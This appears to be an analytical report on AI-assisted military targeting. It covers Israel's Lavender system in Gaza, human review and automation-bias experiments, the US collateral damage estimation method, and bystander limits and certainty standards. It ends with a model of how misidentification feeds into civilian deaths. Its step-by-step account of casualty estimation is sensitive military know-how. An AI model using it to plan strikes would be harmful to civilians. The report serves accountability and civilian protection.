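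Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that not every file requires a lawyer's review and that urgent strikes legitimately use a shorter procedure. Elliott answered that Israel had no troops in Gaza during those first days, so most of the targets were unlikely to be urgent. Neither knew how many of the 3,600 targets were new, and without that number the 17-minute estimate could be much too low or, if the lawyers had other duties, too high. Cox's experience is a good argument for review when there is time. He said that in thousands of file reviews he had very often found problems that a non-specialist would miss, and that on several occasions this averted a strike that would have killed civilians.

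*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The workload arithmetic supports a narrower version of this warning. Software can lengthen a target list much faster than an army can train analysts, so commanders must hold nominations back, find more staff or accept shorter checks.

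Defenders of such systems had already answered this kind of criticism in the debate about Gaza. The Israeli military said its tools had made a human-led process more accurate. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. His argument works only if the targets are right. Tal Mimran, a former Israeli military lawyer who wants Western armies to adopt AI, said it had transformed the pace of targeting but did not think it had transformed the quality.

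Faster software could give reviewers more time if the army kept the number of strikes the same, but it could also let the army strike more or employ fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake.

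### What makes a check effective

More time helps only if the reviewer can check evidence that is independent of the original record. Suppose that in 5 of every 100 files the phone record names the wrong man. An analyst who only rereads the phone record will confirm all five, whether she takes 20 seconds or two hours. If she also checks a second source that wrongly confirms such a man one time in ten, and its errors are unrelated to those in the phone record, she will confirm the wrong man in about one of every 200 files. An informant who learned the phone number from that same record would not help her catch these errors.

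The analyst who heard the motorcycle mechanic talk about carburettors could correct the software because she had evidence beyond the contacts and changes of phone it had analysed. RUSI similarly recommends that analysts corroborate a machine's identification with another kind of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. Israel's old rule of two human sources did roughly this, provided neither had heard the story from the other.

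Evidence that independently answers one question about a target may not help with another. The Post described soldiers who obtained live photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. This comparison could show whether the man in the house was the man on the list, and so catch a phone that had changed hands, but it could not show that he belonged on the list. Some of the soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that the people were still active members.

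A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse a target, and an officer who must treat Lavender's output as an order lacks it. Even formal authority may not be enough if a superior is shouting for more targets and each rejection puts the analyst further behind. According to Mimran, however, reviewers could refuse targets in at least part of the system.

Knowing where the software tends to fail helps reviewers. Officers knew which groups Lavender tended to flag by mistake, so a reviewer with ten minutes could have used them to check whether the target belonged to one of those groups. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and one system could not distinguish the code from ordinary mentions of the fruit. An Arabic speaker might have, but Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists while hiring engineers. Reports to senior commanders also did not indicate whether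 a finding came from an algorithm or a person, so the commanders could not know which kind of mistake to look for.

Somebody should count how many files reviewers reject. If a test has found that 10 percent of a list is wrong and reviewers reject 1 percent, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that the review is good, since rejecting one file in ten at random would leave about the same share of errors among the approved files. A better test is to slip in files known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers approve.

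### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have run tests of this kind to study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should cast doubt on it. RUSI lists automation bias, along with pressure for targets and fatigue, among the likely reasons for cursory checks in Gaza. Air-defence crews have shown both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

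*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten scored rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to identify it. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received advice that the researchers had randomly made right or wrong and attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could then keep their answer or switch.

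How often people switched after advice from an algorithm varied with their knowledge and use of AI. The estimated rate was 20 percent for those with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence that fades with experience. People who got every practice round wrong also switched more often than those who got them all right, at more than 25 percent compared with 18 percent.

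These differences are real but modest, and switching is not the same as automation bias, because people were right to follow the half of the advice that was correct. A low switching rate could reflect good judgment or stubbornness. There is more direct evidence of improvement among people who had done badly in practice. Their accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

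Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group.

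Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was correct. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the algorithm was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described it as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

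The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer, and so to count agreement with the algorithm as rejection of its advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and advice from the algorithm in about 44 percent of rounds, there should be about 519 trials in total, and the analysis has 516.

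The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is encouraging, but it does not prove that training caused the difference. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 percent of practice answers correct against the public's 52 percent. The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI. The cadets still did better after the statistical model accounted for practice scores and AI background. But AI background had no significant effect of its own in that model, which weakens the theory that lessons about AI made the difference. General military training, selection or effort could also explain it.

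Reviewers in a wartime targeting centre work in harder conditions than the cadets, who did ten rounds in a survey that took about 12 minutes. They make dozens of checks a day for weeks. Lavender was also reportedly wrong one time in ten, whereas the cadets' algorithm was wrong about half the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies, so a reviewer who has just seen nine correct nominations may not check the tenth very carefully.

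Participants in the experiment also had two advantages that an army could copy. They had to commit to their own answer before they saw the algorithm's, and in the easier rounds they had the evidence to check the algorithm's answer. An officer who opens a file already marked as a militant's, and whose only check is to listen for a man's voice, has neither advantage.

Kahn and colleagues point out that soldiers may also accept bad advice because their procedures tell them to. In that case the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, not with the operator's judgment. If +972's sources are right that they had to treat Lavender's nominations as orders, training them to be more sceptical would have made little difference unless the army also changed that requirement.

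## Rules on how many bystanders may be killed

Once officers have approved a target, planners forecast what other people the strike will harm, and someone decides how much of that harm is acceptable. The United States has released enough documents to show how its forces make the forecast. Outsiders know about Israel's method mostly from officers who talked to journalists.

### The American estimate, step by step

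The fullest public description is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), Instruction 3160.01B. Newer versions have replaced it, so some details may have changed. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026) cites version E, from July 2024. Analysts qualify after five days of training.

Suppose that US planners want to bomb a warehouse where an armed group keeps rockets. An analyst first confirms that somebody has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) permit an attack. She outlines the warehouse on an aerial image, and if the image is more than 90 days old, she must tell the commander about the extra risk. If the building also has a civilian use, she treats it as "dual-use" and counts everybody inside as a civilian casualty unless intelligence shows otherwise.

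She then looks up the weapon's collateral effects radius, the distance within which it poses an unacceptable risk to civilians. The figure combines the reach of blast and fragments with the likely error in aiming the weapon and locating the target. She marks that distance around the warehouse and searches the area for homes, schools, tents and other civilian objects. If she finds none, the estimate is "low" and she can stop. If she finds any, she moves up to the next of five levels and assumes a more specific weapon, usually one with a smaller radius. The pilot must then use that weapon.

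| Level | Weapon the analyst assumes | Risk the method accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional US weapon | Under 10% chance of a serious wound to a person standing in the open |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon | Same as level 1 |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | Same as level 1 |
| 4 | Usually a warhead that bursts underground or inside the target | Under 1% structural damage to nearby buildings |
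| 5 | The weapon chosen earlier | Estimated casualties no higher than the bystander limit |

A "low" result still allows some risk. At the first three levels, a person in the open just outside the radius may have almost a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. If 20 people stood there, up to two would be seriously wounded on average, but the analyst would not estimate casualties. The real risk is usually smaller because the tables round the distances up and most people stand further away.

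At level 4, the type of building matters because some structures resist blast better than others. If the analyst can't tell what a building is made of, she uses an average value. She also assumes that civilians are indoors, where the main dangers are collapse and flying debris. According to the instruction, nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown by a blast, although troops had seen that the debris was a significant hazard.

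Planners can reduce the danger by delaying the fuze so that the bomb bursts underground, attacking from a direction that throws fragments away from homes, moving the aim point, or taking account of walls that shield people nearby. Some methods shift the risk from one group to another. For example, a bomb that bursts in the air does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous to anyone outdoors.

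If civilians remain at risk after all this, the analyst estimates how many the strike will hurt:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a table for the country or region, which gives typical population densities for homes, schools, shops and so on during the day, at night and during special events. The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for buildings that extend into the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 for buildings that extend only into the outer half.

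In the warehouse example, the block of flats next door has 7,200 square feet of floor space, and a quarter of it, 1,800 square feet, is within the radius. The invented densities are 4 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 10 at night. With a factor of 1, the analyst gets 7.2 casualties by day, which she rounds up to 8, and 18 at night. If the bystander limit is 10, she calls the strike "low" and restricts it to daytime. A smaller bomb might reduce the factor to 0.25, which would lower the estimate to 2 by day and 5 at night even if the bomb affected the same floor area.

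If the estimates for every time of day exceed the limit, the strike is classed as "high", and the request goes to the defence secretary or the president unless they have delegated the decision. The limit therefore determines who must approve the strike but does not forbid it. It also covers injuries, although officials and journalists usually describe it as a number of deaths. The Joint Staff's briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) tells planners to ask how many civilians the attack will injure or kill.

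The estimate depends heavily on the density table. If displaced relatives have doubled the number of people in the flats, the correct daytime estimate is 15, and the strike exceeds the limit without anyone knowing. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily in 2021 that he and his colleagues had used historical census figures, probably very old ones.

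### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It does not count people whose presence planners can't predict, such as drivers and pedestrians. It also leaves out secondary explosions, so the analyst would not count anyone killed when the rockets in the warehouse exploded. The instruction does not require an estimate for tank guns, or for aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres.

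A US strike in Mosul, Iraq, in March 2017 shows how serious these gaps can be. According to Defense Daily, an aircraft bombed two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb set off explosives the group had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved the strike if he had known.

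In urgent strikes, a controller on the ground or the aircrew may make a "field" estimate, typically by voice. The instruction calls this a degraded mode that can increase the risk.

The largest omission is the possibility that the target itself is wrong, as with the motorcycle mechanic. The analyst must check that somebody has identified the target, but she doesn't have to repeat the work. If a civilian building is wrongly recorded as purely military, she won't count anybody inside it. According to a footnote in the instruction, "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification".

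In *Guest Post*, the law professor Gregory McNeal gives figures for operations under US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Afghanistan. He reports that fewer than 1 percent of pre-planned operations that followed the method caused civilian casualties. Failed identification accounted for 70 percent of those incidents and weapon malfunction for 22 percent. In the other 8 percent, a commander had knowingly accepted the harm as proportionate. If these figures are right, a stricter bystander limit would have prevented few of the incidents, because 92 percent had causes that the estimate does not cover.

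However, the figures count incidents rather than people, and one deliberate strike on a crowded building can kill more civilians than many mistakes combined. They also omit casualties the military did not notice. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, attributes about half of all US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification. Its figure includes decisions by troops on the ground, such as those who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Both sources suggest that identification deserves at least as much attention as the limit.

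McNeal describes a bomb that will kill everyone in Rooms 1 and 2 of a house but nobody in Room 3. Planners can spare the people in Room 2 by using a smaller bomb or by setting it off in the far corner of Room 1. But if the civilians are in Room 1 and the fighters have moved to Room 3, the bomb will kill the civilians and spare the fighters, even if planners calculated its effects precisely.

### Limits in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria

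Peter Gersten, who ran a US drone operations cell in 2001, traces the bystander limit to the first day of the war in Afghanistan. He told Defense Daily that his team had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people with him were not civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards.

Central Command held a conference some months later to set limits in advance. If the limit was six and there were four bystanders, a general could go ahead without further argument from the lawyers. By Gersten's account, commanders wanted a limit partly because it would let them strike.

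The limit on bystander deaths was 30 at the start of the Iraq war in 2003. McNeal reports that around 2005, a pre-planned strike in Iraq needed the defence secretary's approval if planners expected 30 or more civilian casualties. In Afghanistan around 2010, a strike needed that approval if they expected even one. The difference was partly political. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) explained that the limit in Afghanistan was zero because civilian deaths damaged relations with the country's government, while in Iraq and Syria the Pentagon saw Islamic State as a greater threat. Limits also varied with the importance of the target. Gersten said the limit would have been 30 for a strike on Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander.

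Early in the campaign against Islamic State, the limit on civilian deaths was zero for most targets. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes an official report on a strike in Hatra, Iraq, that had violated this limit, which the report wrote as "NCV = 0". In April 2016, Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* reported that commanders could now accept more civilian deaths. Defense Daily says the rule was relaxed at the end of that year, so the change may have happened in stages.

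By then Gersten was a deputy commander of the campaign. He said he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and that Austin told him to use his own judgment "100 times out of 100". Gersten may have asked only when he had a strong case. Still, if his account is accurate, referring the decision to Austin caused some delay without stopping any strike he proposed.

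Confirmed civilian casualties rose at times between 2015 and 2017. The Cipher Brief's *After Israel’s Retaliation Against Iran, What Comes Next?* cites a partly declassified Pentagon report, which found that letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes was not a major cause of these increases. The report relied on confirmed casualties, so it couldn't account for any that the military had missed.

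The Pentagon stopped using bystander limits in 2018 and removed them from version C of the instruction. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the limits had not been "effective or useful". In 2021, officials and advocates were still discussing whether to bring back a numerical limit or adopt some other measure.

### Whether a number restrains commanders

Supporters of a fixed limit argue that it forces a conversation that might not otherwise happen. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, called the limit a "forcing mechanism". Chris Woods, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, said airmen are often too far removed from the people below and need checks. He claimed there was strong evidence that lower limits lead to better outcomes for civilians.

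Woods may be right, but the comparison is difficult because US forces relaxed their limits as the campaign against Islamic State moved into the dense streets of Mosul, where strikes would probably have killed more civilians under any limit. A fair test would compare similar strikes in similar places under different limits.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objects that a limit of zero is far stricter than the law requires. He argues that it gives an enemy time to commit more atrocities and encourages fighters to surround themselves with civilians. Gersten objects that a number cannot capture the confusion of war and that commanders train all their lives to make such judgments.

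Another worry is that an officer who is allowed ten casualties may stop looking for ways to reduce an estimate of nine. He may also assume that any strike within the limit is legally proportionate. A limit can't settle that question, because a strike that would kill five civilians may be excessive if the target is a junior fighter but lawful if that fighter is about to launch a missile. The 2015 instruction tells commanders to ask both whether the harm is excessive and whether the decision must go to a higher level, but an officer in a hurry may ask only the second question.

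Some critics call the limit a war crime. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, rejects that charge because it does not fit the mental element (guilty state of mind) required by the statute of the International Criminal Court. That seems right about the limit itself, since referring difficult cases to a senior officer is not an order to kill anybody. A particular strike below the limit may still be unlawful.

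A limit on bystander deaths probably restrains commanders when it is low, when senior officers sometimes refuse requests to exceed it, and when commanders still have to justify the strikes below it. Without those conditions, it mostly sets how much harm commanders can cause without asking for approval.

### Israeli limits after 7 October 2023

Two sources told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war, the Israeli army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior Hamas operative that Lavender marked. According to Common Dreams' summary of the investigation, the army authorised killing more than 100 civilians for a senior Hamas official.

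A December 2024 New York Times investigation by Kingsley and colleagues gives similar figures. It describes an order on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. On a few occasions, senior commanders approved attacks on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often had to conclude before a strike that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached ten.

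Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* cites a Washington Post report that the limit on civilian deaths rose from one to 15 for each high-level operative. This probably confuses junior and senior operatives, since the other accounts give a limit of 15 or 20 for junior operatives and far more for senior ones.

These figures are maximums. An entrepreneur quoted by Common Dreams calculated that killing 20 civilians for one target means about 95 percent of the dead are civilians. That is correct for a strike that reaches the limit, but many strikes would have had lower estimates, so the percentage is a poor guide to the civilian share of deaths in the war as a whole.

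The Times also reported that an order on 8 October capped the number of civilians strikes could endanger at 500 a day, and that the army removed the cap two days later. At the early pace of about 320 targets a day, the cap would have allowed an average of fewer than two civilians per target, which is far stricter than the limit of 20.

To apply a limit, officers needed to know how many people were in each house. In earlier wars, they had often watched a building to find out. +972's sources said the army used software after 7 October that estimated how many residents had left a neighbourhood. If half had left, officers counted a house that usually held ten people as holding five. The Times similarly described a crude model that relied mainly on mobile phone use across a wider area.

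An estimate like this can be correct as an average for a neighbourhood but wrong for nearly every house in it. If ten people lived in each house and half of the families have left, the estimate is five people per house, but each house holds either ten people or nobody. With a limit of five, an officer using the estimate would approve a strike on any of the houses, and half of those strikes would exceed the limit.

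The error was probably worse for men whom "Where's Daddy?" tracked to their homes, because a man is more likely to come home to a house where his family still lives. The army would therefore have tended to select occupied houses while using an average that included empty ones. Neither investigation reports measuring this effect.

The military rejects much of this. In its 2024 statement to The Guardian, it said officers assess the expected harm separately for each strike, using a variety of methods, and do not apply a general rule. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said its forces had followed the law. The military has not published the limits or the method, so outsiders can't check whether officers treated 20 as a ceiling or as standing permission.

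According to the Times, the army began to tighten the limits in November 2023, when it required officers to get special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. By late January 2024, officers needed special permission for nearly all deadly strikes, except those on the most senior commanders, though the rules remained looser than before the war. Lawfare suggested in 2026 that Israeli tactics in Gaza and Lebanon had changed what other governments regard as an acceptable level of civilian harm.

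### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

Some US rules also specify how sure a commander must be about who the target is and whether civilians are present. The 2009 Joint Staff briefing defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. "Near certainty" is a stricter standard. The rules give no percentage for either phrase, so it is unclear whether a list that is 90 percent right would meet either standard.

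President Barack Obama adopted the stricter standard in 2013 for strikes outside active war zones. The White House's *Presidential Policy Guidance* normally required near certainty that the person was "in fact the lawful target" and was at the place of the attack. It also required near certainty that no civilians would be injured or killed. The table shows how later administrations changed these standards.

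| Rules | Identity or presence of the target | Absence of civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| Trump, first term | Reasonable certainty, reportedly | Near certainty, with exceptions for adult men |
| Biden, 2022 | Probably reasonable certainty | Near certainty |

Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* describes the first-term Trump rules. The exceptions became public later. Common Dreams (2021) quotes a New York Times report that the rules for certain countries often required only reasonable certainty that a strike would not harm civilian men, but still required near certainty for women and children. The lower standard made it easier to strike a place where unidentified men were present, although the law gives civilian men the same protection as women and children.

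President Joe Biden's guidance returned policy to where it had been at the end of the Obama administration, according to Miller in *New Biden counterterror strategy puts limits on drone use*. The standard for identifying targets may be an exception. The government blacked out that standard when it released the rules, but The New York Times judged from the length of the gap that the missing words were "reasonable certainty". Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, found that wording notable after misidentifications such as the one in Kabul, where a US drone strike killed ten civilians in August 2021.

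Just Security also interprets the Obama rules as setting no standard of certainty for deciding that someone was a terrorist in the first place. Lavender was built to help with that decision, so strict rules about a target's presence would not have corrected a wrongful nomination.

Some evidence suggests that the near-certainty standard protects civilians. *Double Standards* (2021) studied US drone strikes in Pakistan and estimated that the standard had averted civilian casualties. It valued the averted casualties at 80 to 260 million dollars, using a method that economists apply to safety rules. However, the standard's effect is hard to isolate because the campaign in Pakistan was already shrinking when Obama announced the policy.

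President Donald Trump loosened the rules again in his second term. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive in February 2025 that eased limits on strikes outside conventional battlefields and broadened the range of people US forces could target. Hegseth confirmed the report, according to The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes*. An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* said senior officers no longer had to ask the White House before attacking groups the government had designated as terrorist. These changes affect who may approve a strike and whom it may target, but don't by themselves lower the required certainty.

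In the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US*, a general credits the looser rules with speeding up operations against the Houthis in Yemen in 2025. When the war on Iran began in 2026, Hegseth said US forces had "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement".

Savage notes in *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* that the Pentagon's law-of-war manual lets policymakers demand more certainty about a target than the law requires. Hegseth has long opposed such extra requirements, arguing that they put soldiers at greater risk. Retired commanders reply that killing civilians by mistake creates new enemies. Hegseth later emphasized precautions more and said that no country takes more of them.

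Hegseth has also removed people who would help apply these standards. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that he abolished the "civilian environment teams", which were meant to limit harm during operations, and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. According to ProPublica, about 200 staff were once assigned to reducing civilian harm. Commanders can still insist on near certainty without these people, but will have less help finding out who lives next to a target.

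### Software for collateral estimates

Software has been part of this work since at least 2009, when the first version of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, named two authorised programs. The Pentagon later introduced DCiDE and then built it into another tool, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, which it says streamlined and automated the process. A program that applies the same formula to the same density table works faster but does not make the estimate more accurate.

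Palantir, which built Maven, claims its newer tools improve the information that goes into an estimate. Its engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Collateral Concern Check looks for schools, hospitals and homes within a chosen distance of a proposed target. The search always includes the US no-strike list of protected places, which can be out of date, and customers can add other data, such as phone locations or recent photographs. A second product, Target Workbench, can use AI to look for civilians passing through an area, and a person confirms or rejects what it finds.

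These are a vendor's claims, but they address real weaknesses. The standard method leaves out most passers-by, and phone data could show that displaced families have filled a building. Garlasco worked with a US university on a similar use of phone data. The Israeli model also used phone data, but the sources who described it thought it was very inaccurate. A phone count for one building on the night of the strike is far more useful than a neighbourhood average, but even a good count will miss children who have no phone.

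There is little public evidence that any of these tools makes estimates more accurate. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to measure a single tool's effect on civilian casualties, because many other things influence them. Larry Lewis of CNA, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He said such statistics were practical, and were necessary because predicted and actual harm differ.

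Lewis has the better argument. The Pentagon could test a tool without isolating its effect on every death in a war. It could take a sample of strikes, compare each forecast with what investigators found on the ground, and see whether the errors were smaller when planners had used the tool. But Garlasco said that the US military had stopped its ground investigations in Afghanistan in 2015, and in 2021 The New York Times reported that officials had admitted the military had not analysed its own casualty assessments together to look for patterns. Defense Daily also reports the argument that better calibration could help commanders, since a model that overestimates harm may stop strikes that would have hurt nobody.

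Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, thinks AI could help armies model damage to infrastructure such as water systems, but sees a tension between its speed and a thorough study of who lives near a target. Deptula welcomes the tools and says that policy, not a lack of technology, held up strikes in Afghanistan. He doubts they would be much use in a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day and few civilians near the most important ones. A defence official told the magazine that striking at that pace would put civilians at much higher risk.

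Dorsey and Moffett object in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that a strike can count as precise because it hit the intended point, even if the people there were not lawful targets. Better forecasts of blast and occupancy do not solve this problem. A search like Palantir's might reveal that the target itself is a school, but only if one of the lists shows that the building has become one.

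## How error rate, review and bystander limits combine

A simple model can estimate how many civilians an army should expect to kill from the share of targets identified wrongly, the quality of the review and the number of bystanders killed. The inputs below are invented for illustration.

### A small model

Suppose that software nominates people, reviewers approve or reject each nomination, and the army strikes everyone they approve. The model needs six quantities:

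- *e* is the wrong share of nominations.
- *b* is the probability that reviewers approve a wrong nomination.
- *a* is the probability that they approve a right one.
- *w* is the wrong share of approved strikes.
- *S* is the number of strikes.
- *m* is the average number of bystanders each strike kills.

Of all nominations, a fraction eb is wrong and gets through review, and a fraction (1 − e)a is right and gets through. So

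w = eb ÷ [eb + (1 − e)a]

Suppose e is 0.10 and reviewers approve every real fighter, so a is 1. If they also approve every civilian, b is 1 and w stays at 10 percent. If they catch one wrong nomination in ten, w is 9.1 percent, and if they catch half, it is 5.3 percent. Wolf calls the share they catch the "detection rate", which is 1 − b. Rejecting real fighters raises w. If reviewers catch half of the wrong nominations but also reject a fifth of the right ones, w is 6.5 percent.

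Two more formulas turn w into deaths:

all civilian deaths = S × (m + w)

deaths in strikes on people who were not lawful targets = S × w × (1 + m)

With 1,000 strikes, a w of 0.10 and an m of 3, the army kills 3,100 civilians. Of these, 3,000 are bystanders and 100 are people it targeted by mistake. The mistaken strikes killed 400 of the civilians, because 300 bystanders died alongside the 100 people wrongly targeted.

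The extra 300 deaths are bystanders like the motorcycle mechanic's neighbours. The planner treats him as a fighter and accepts that the bomb will probably kill three of them. The army allowed those three deaths for the sake of killing a fighter, but killing the mechanic brings no military advantage, so nothing justifies them. The same is true of every wrong nomination, so a force that counted only the people it had targeted by mistake would report 100 deaths and leave out the 300 bystanders.

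The table varies w and m for 1,000 strikes.

| w | m | All civilian deaths | Deaths in mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 3,050 | 200 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 600 | 150 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 3,100 | 400 |
| 0.10 | 15 | 15,100 | 1,600 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 3,500 | 2,000 |

The row with 15 bystanders would describe an army with a limit of 15 only if every strike reached the limit.

Better review saves more civilians when the army drops the strikes its reviewers reject than when it replaces them. The table holds the number of strikes at 1,000, so halving w from 0.10 to 0.05 saves only 50 lives out of 3,100. Suppose the army starts with 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, and its reviewers catch 50. If the army drops those 50 strikes, it kills 2,900 civilians, which is 200 fewer. If a commander insists on 1,000 strikes and the reviewers fill the gap from the same list, the total rises to about 3,050.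 Compared with dropping the strikes, replacing them kills 47 more fighters and about 150 more civilians.

### Changing the assumptions

In the model, every bomb kills its target. If only 80 percent did, the army would kill 80 of the 100 wrongly targeted people, and the total would fall only to 3,080 because the same bystanders would die either way.

It matters more whether mistaken strikes kill as many bystanders as correct ones. A civilian who doesn't know he is on a list will sleep at home with his family, while a fighter may be hiding elsewhere. If mistaken strikes kill five bystanders each and correct ones three, mistaken strikes cause 600 civilian deaths and the total is 3,300.

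w also has to include mistakes that happen after approval. In the earlier example, phones that had changed hands raised the wrong share from 10 to 14.5 percent, and at that rate mistaken strikes would kill 580 people. An officer may be certain that the man in the house is the man on the list, but if the list is 90 percent right, the chance that he is a lawful target is still only 90 percent. The Obama-era policy left the standard for deciding who was a terrorist to lower-level rules of engagement and targeting guidance, according to Just Security.

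The least obvious assumption is that e and b are independent, so that lowering the software's error rate lowers the share of wrong strikes in proportion. Suppose that ten of every 100 nominations are wrong. Reviewers catch the five obvious mistakes, such as women on a list of male fighters, but miss the other five, who are men who share a fighter's name. After review, five of 95 strikes are wrong. If engineers then stop the software from nominating the women, the share of nominations that are wrong falls from 10 to 5.3 percent, but five of 95 strikes are still wrong, because reviewers were already catching the mistakes that the engineers removed.

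Shoker and Dorsey argue for testing the model, data, screens, operators, command structure and pace together, because a model that does acceptably on a benchmark may behave very differently when people must process thousands of outputs. The example supports them. An army can measure e by testing the software and b by testing the reviewers, but if the two are related, it can find w only by checking a sample of the strikes it approved.

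### A bystander limit when identity is uncertain

Planners apply the bystander limit as if the target were certainly a fighter. They could instead adjust it for doubt. Suppose that an army will accept up to L bystander deaths to kill a certain kind of fighter, and that the chance of the target being a civilian is w. The expected advantage is then only 1 − w of what the limit assumed, which would justify at most L(1 − w) civilian deaths. The target himself is one of those expected deaths, with probability w. That leaves

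adjusted limit for bystanders = L(1 − w) − w

A limit of 15 falls to 13.4 when w is 0.10 and to 7 when w is 0.50.

The discount has legal support. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) weigh expected civilian harm against the value of the attacker's intended effect multiplied by the probability of achieving it. They break that probability into the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the weapon kills the target, and how closely his death is tied to the military effect. If these were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the expected advantage would be 36 percent of its full value, and a limit of 15 would fall to 5.4 before any subtraction for the target himself. That reduction may be too large, because whoever set the limit could already have allowed for missed shots and for leaders the enemy quickly replaces.

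Subtracting w goes a step beyond Schmitt and Schauss's formula. They weigh the danger to a misidentified person earlier, when they ask whether the army may attack the target at all. They also warn against applying any of their formulas mechanically, since nobody can put an exact number on military value. In the Gotovina case, prosecutors at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had similarly argued that the advantage of an attack depends on the likelihood of destroying the target, though this was not a ruling.

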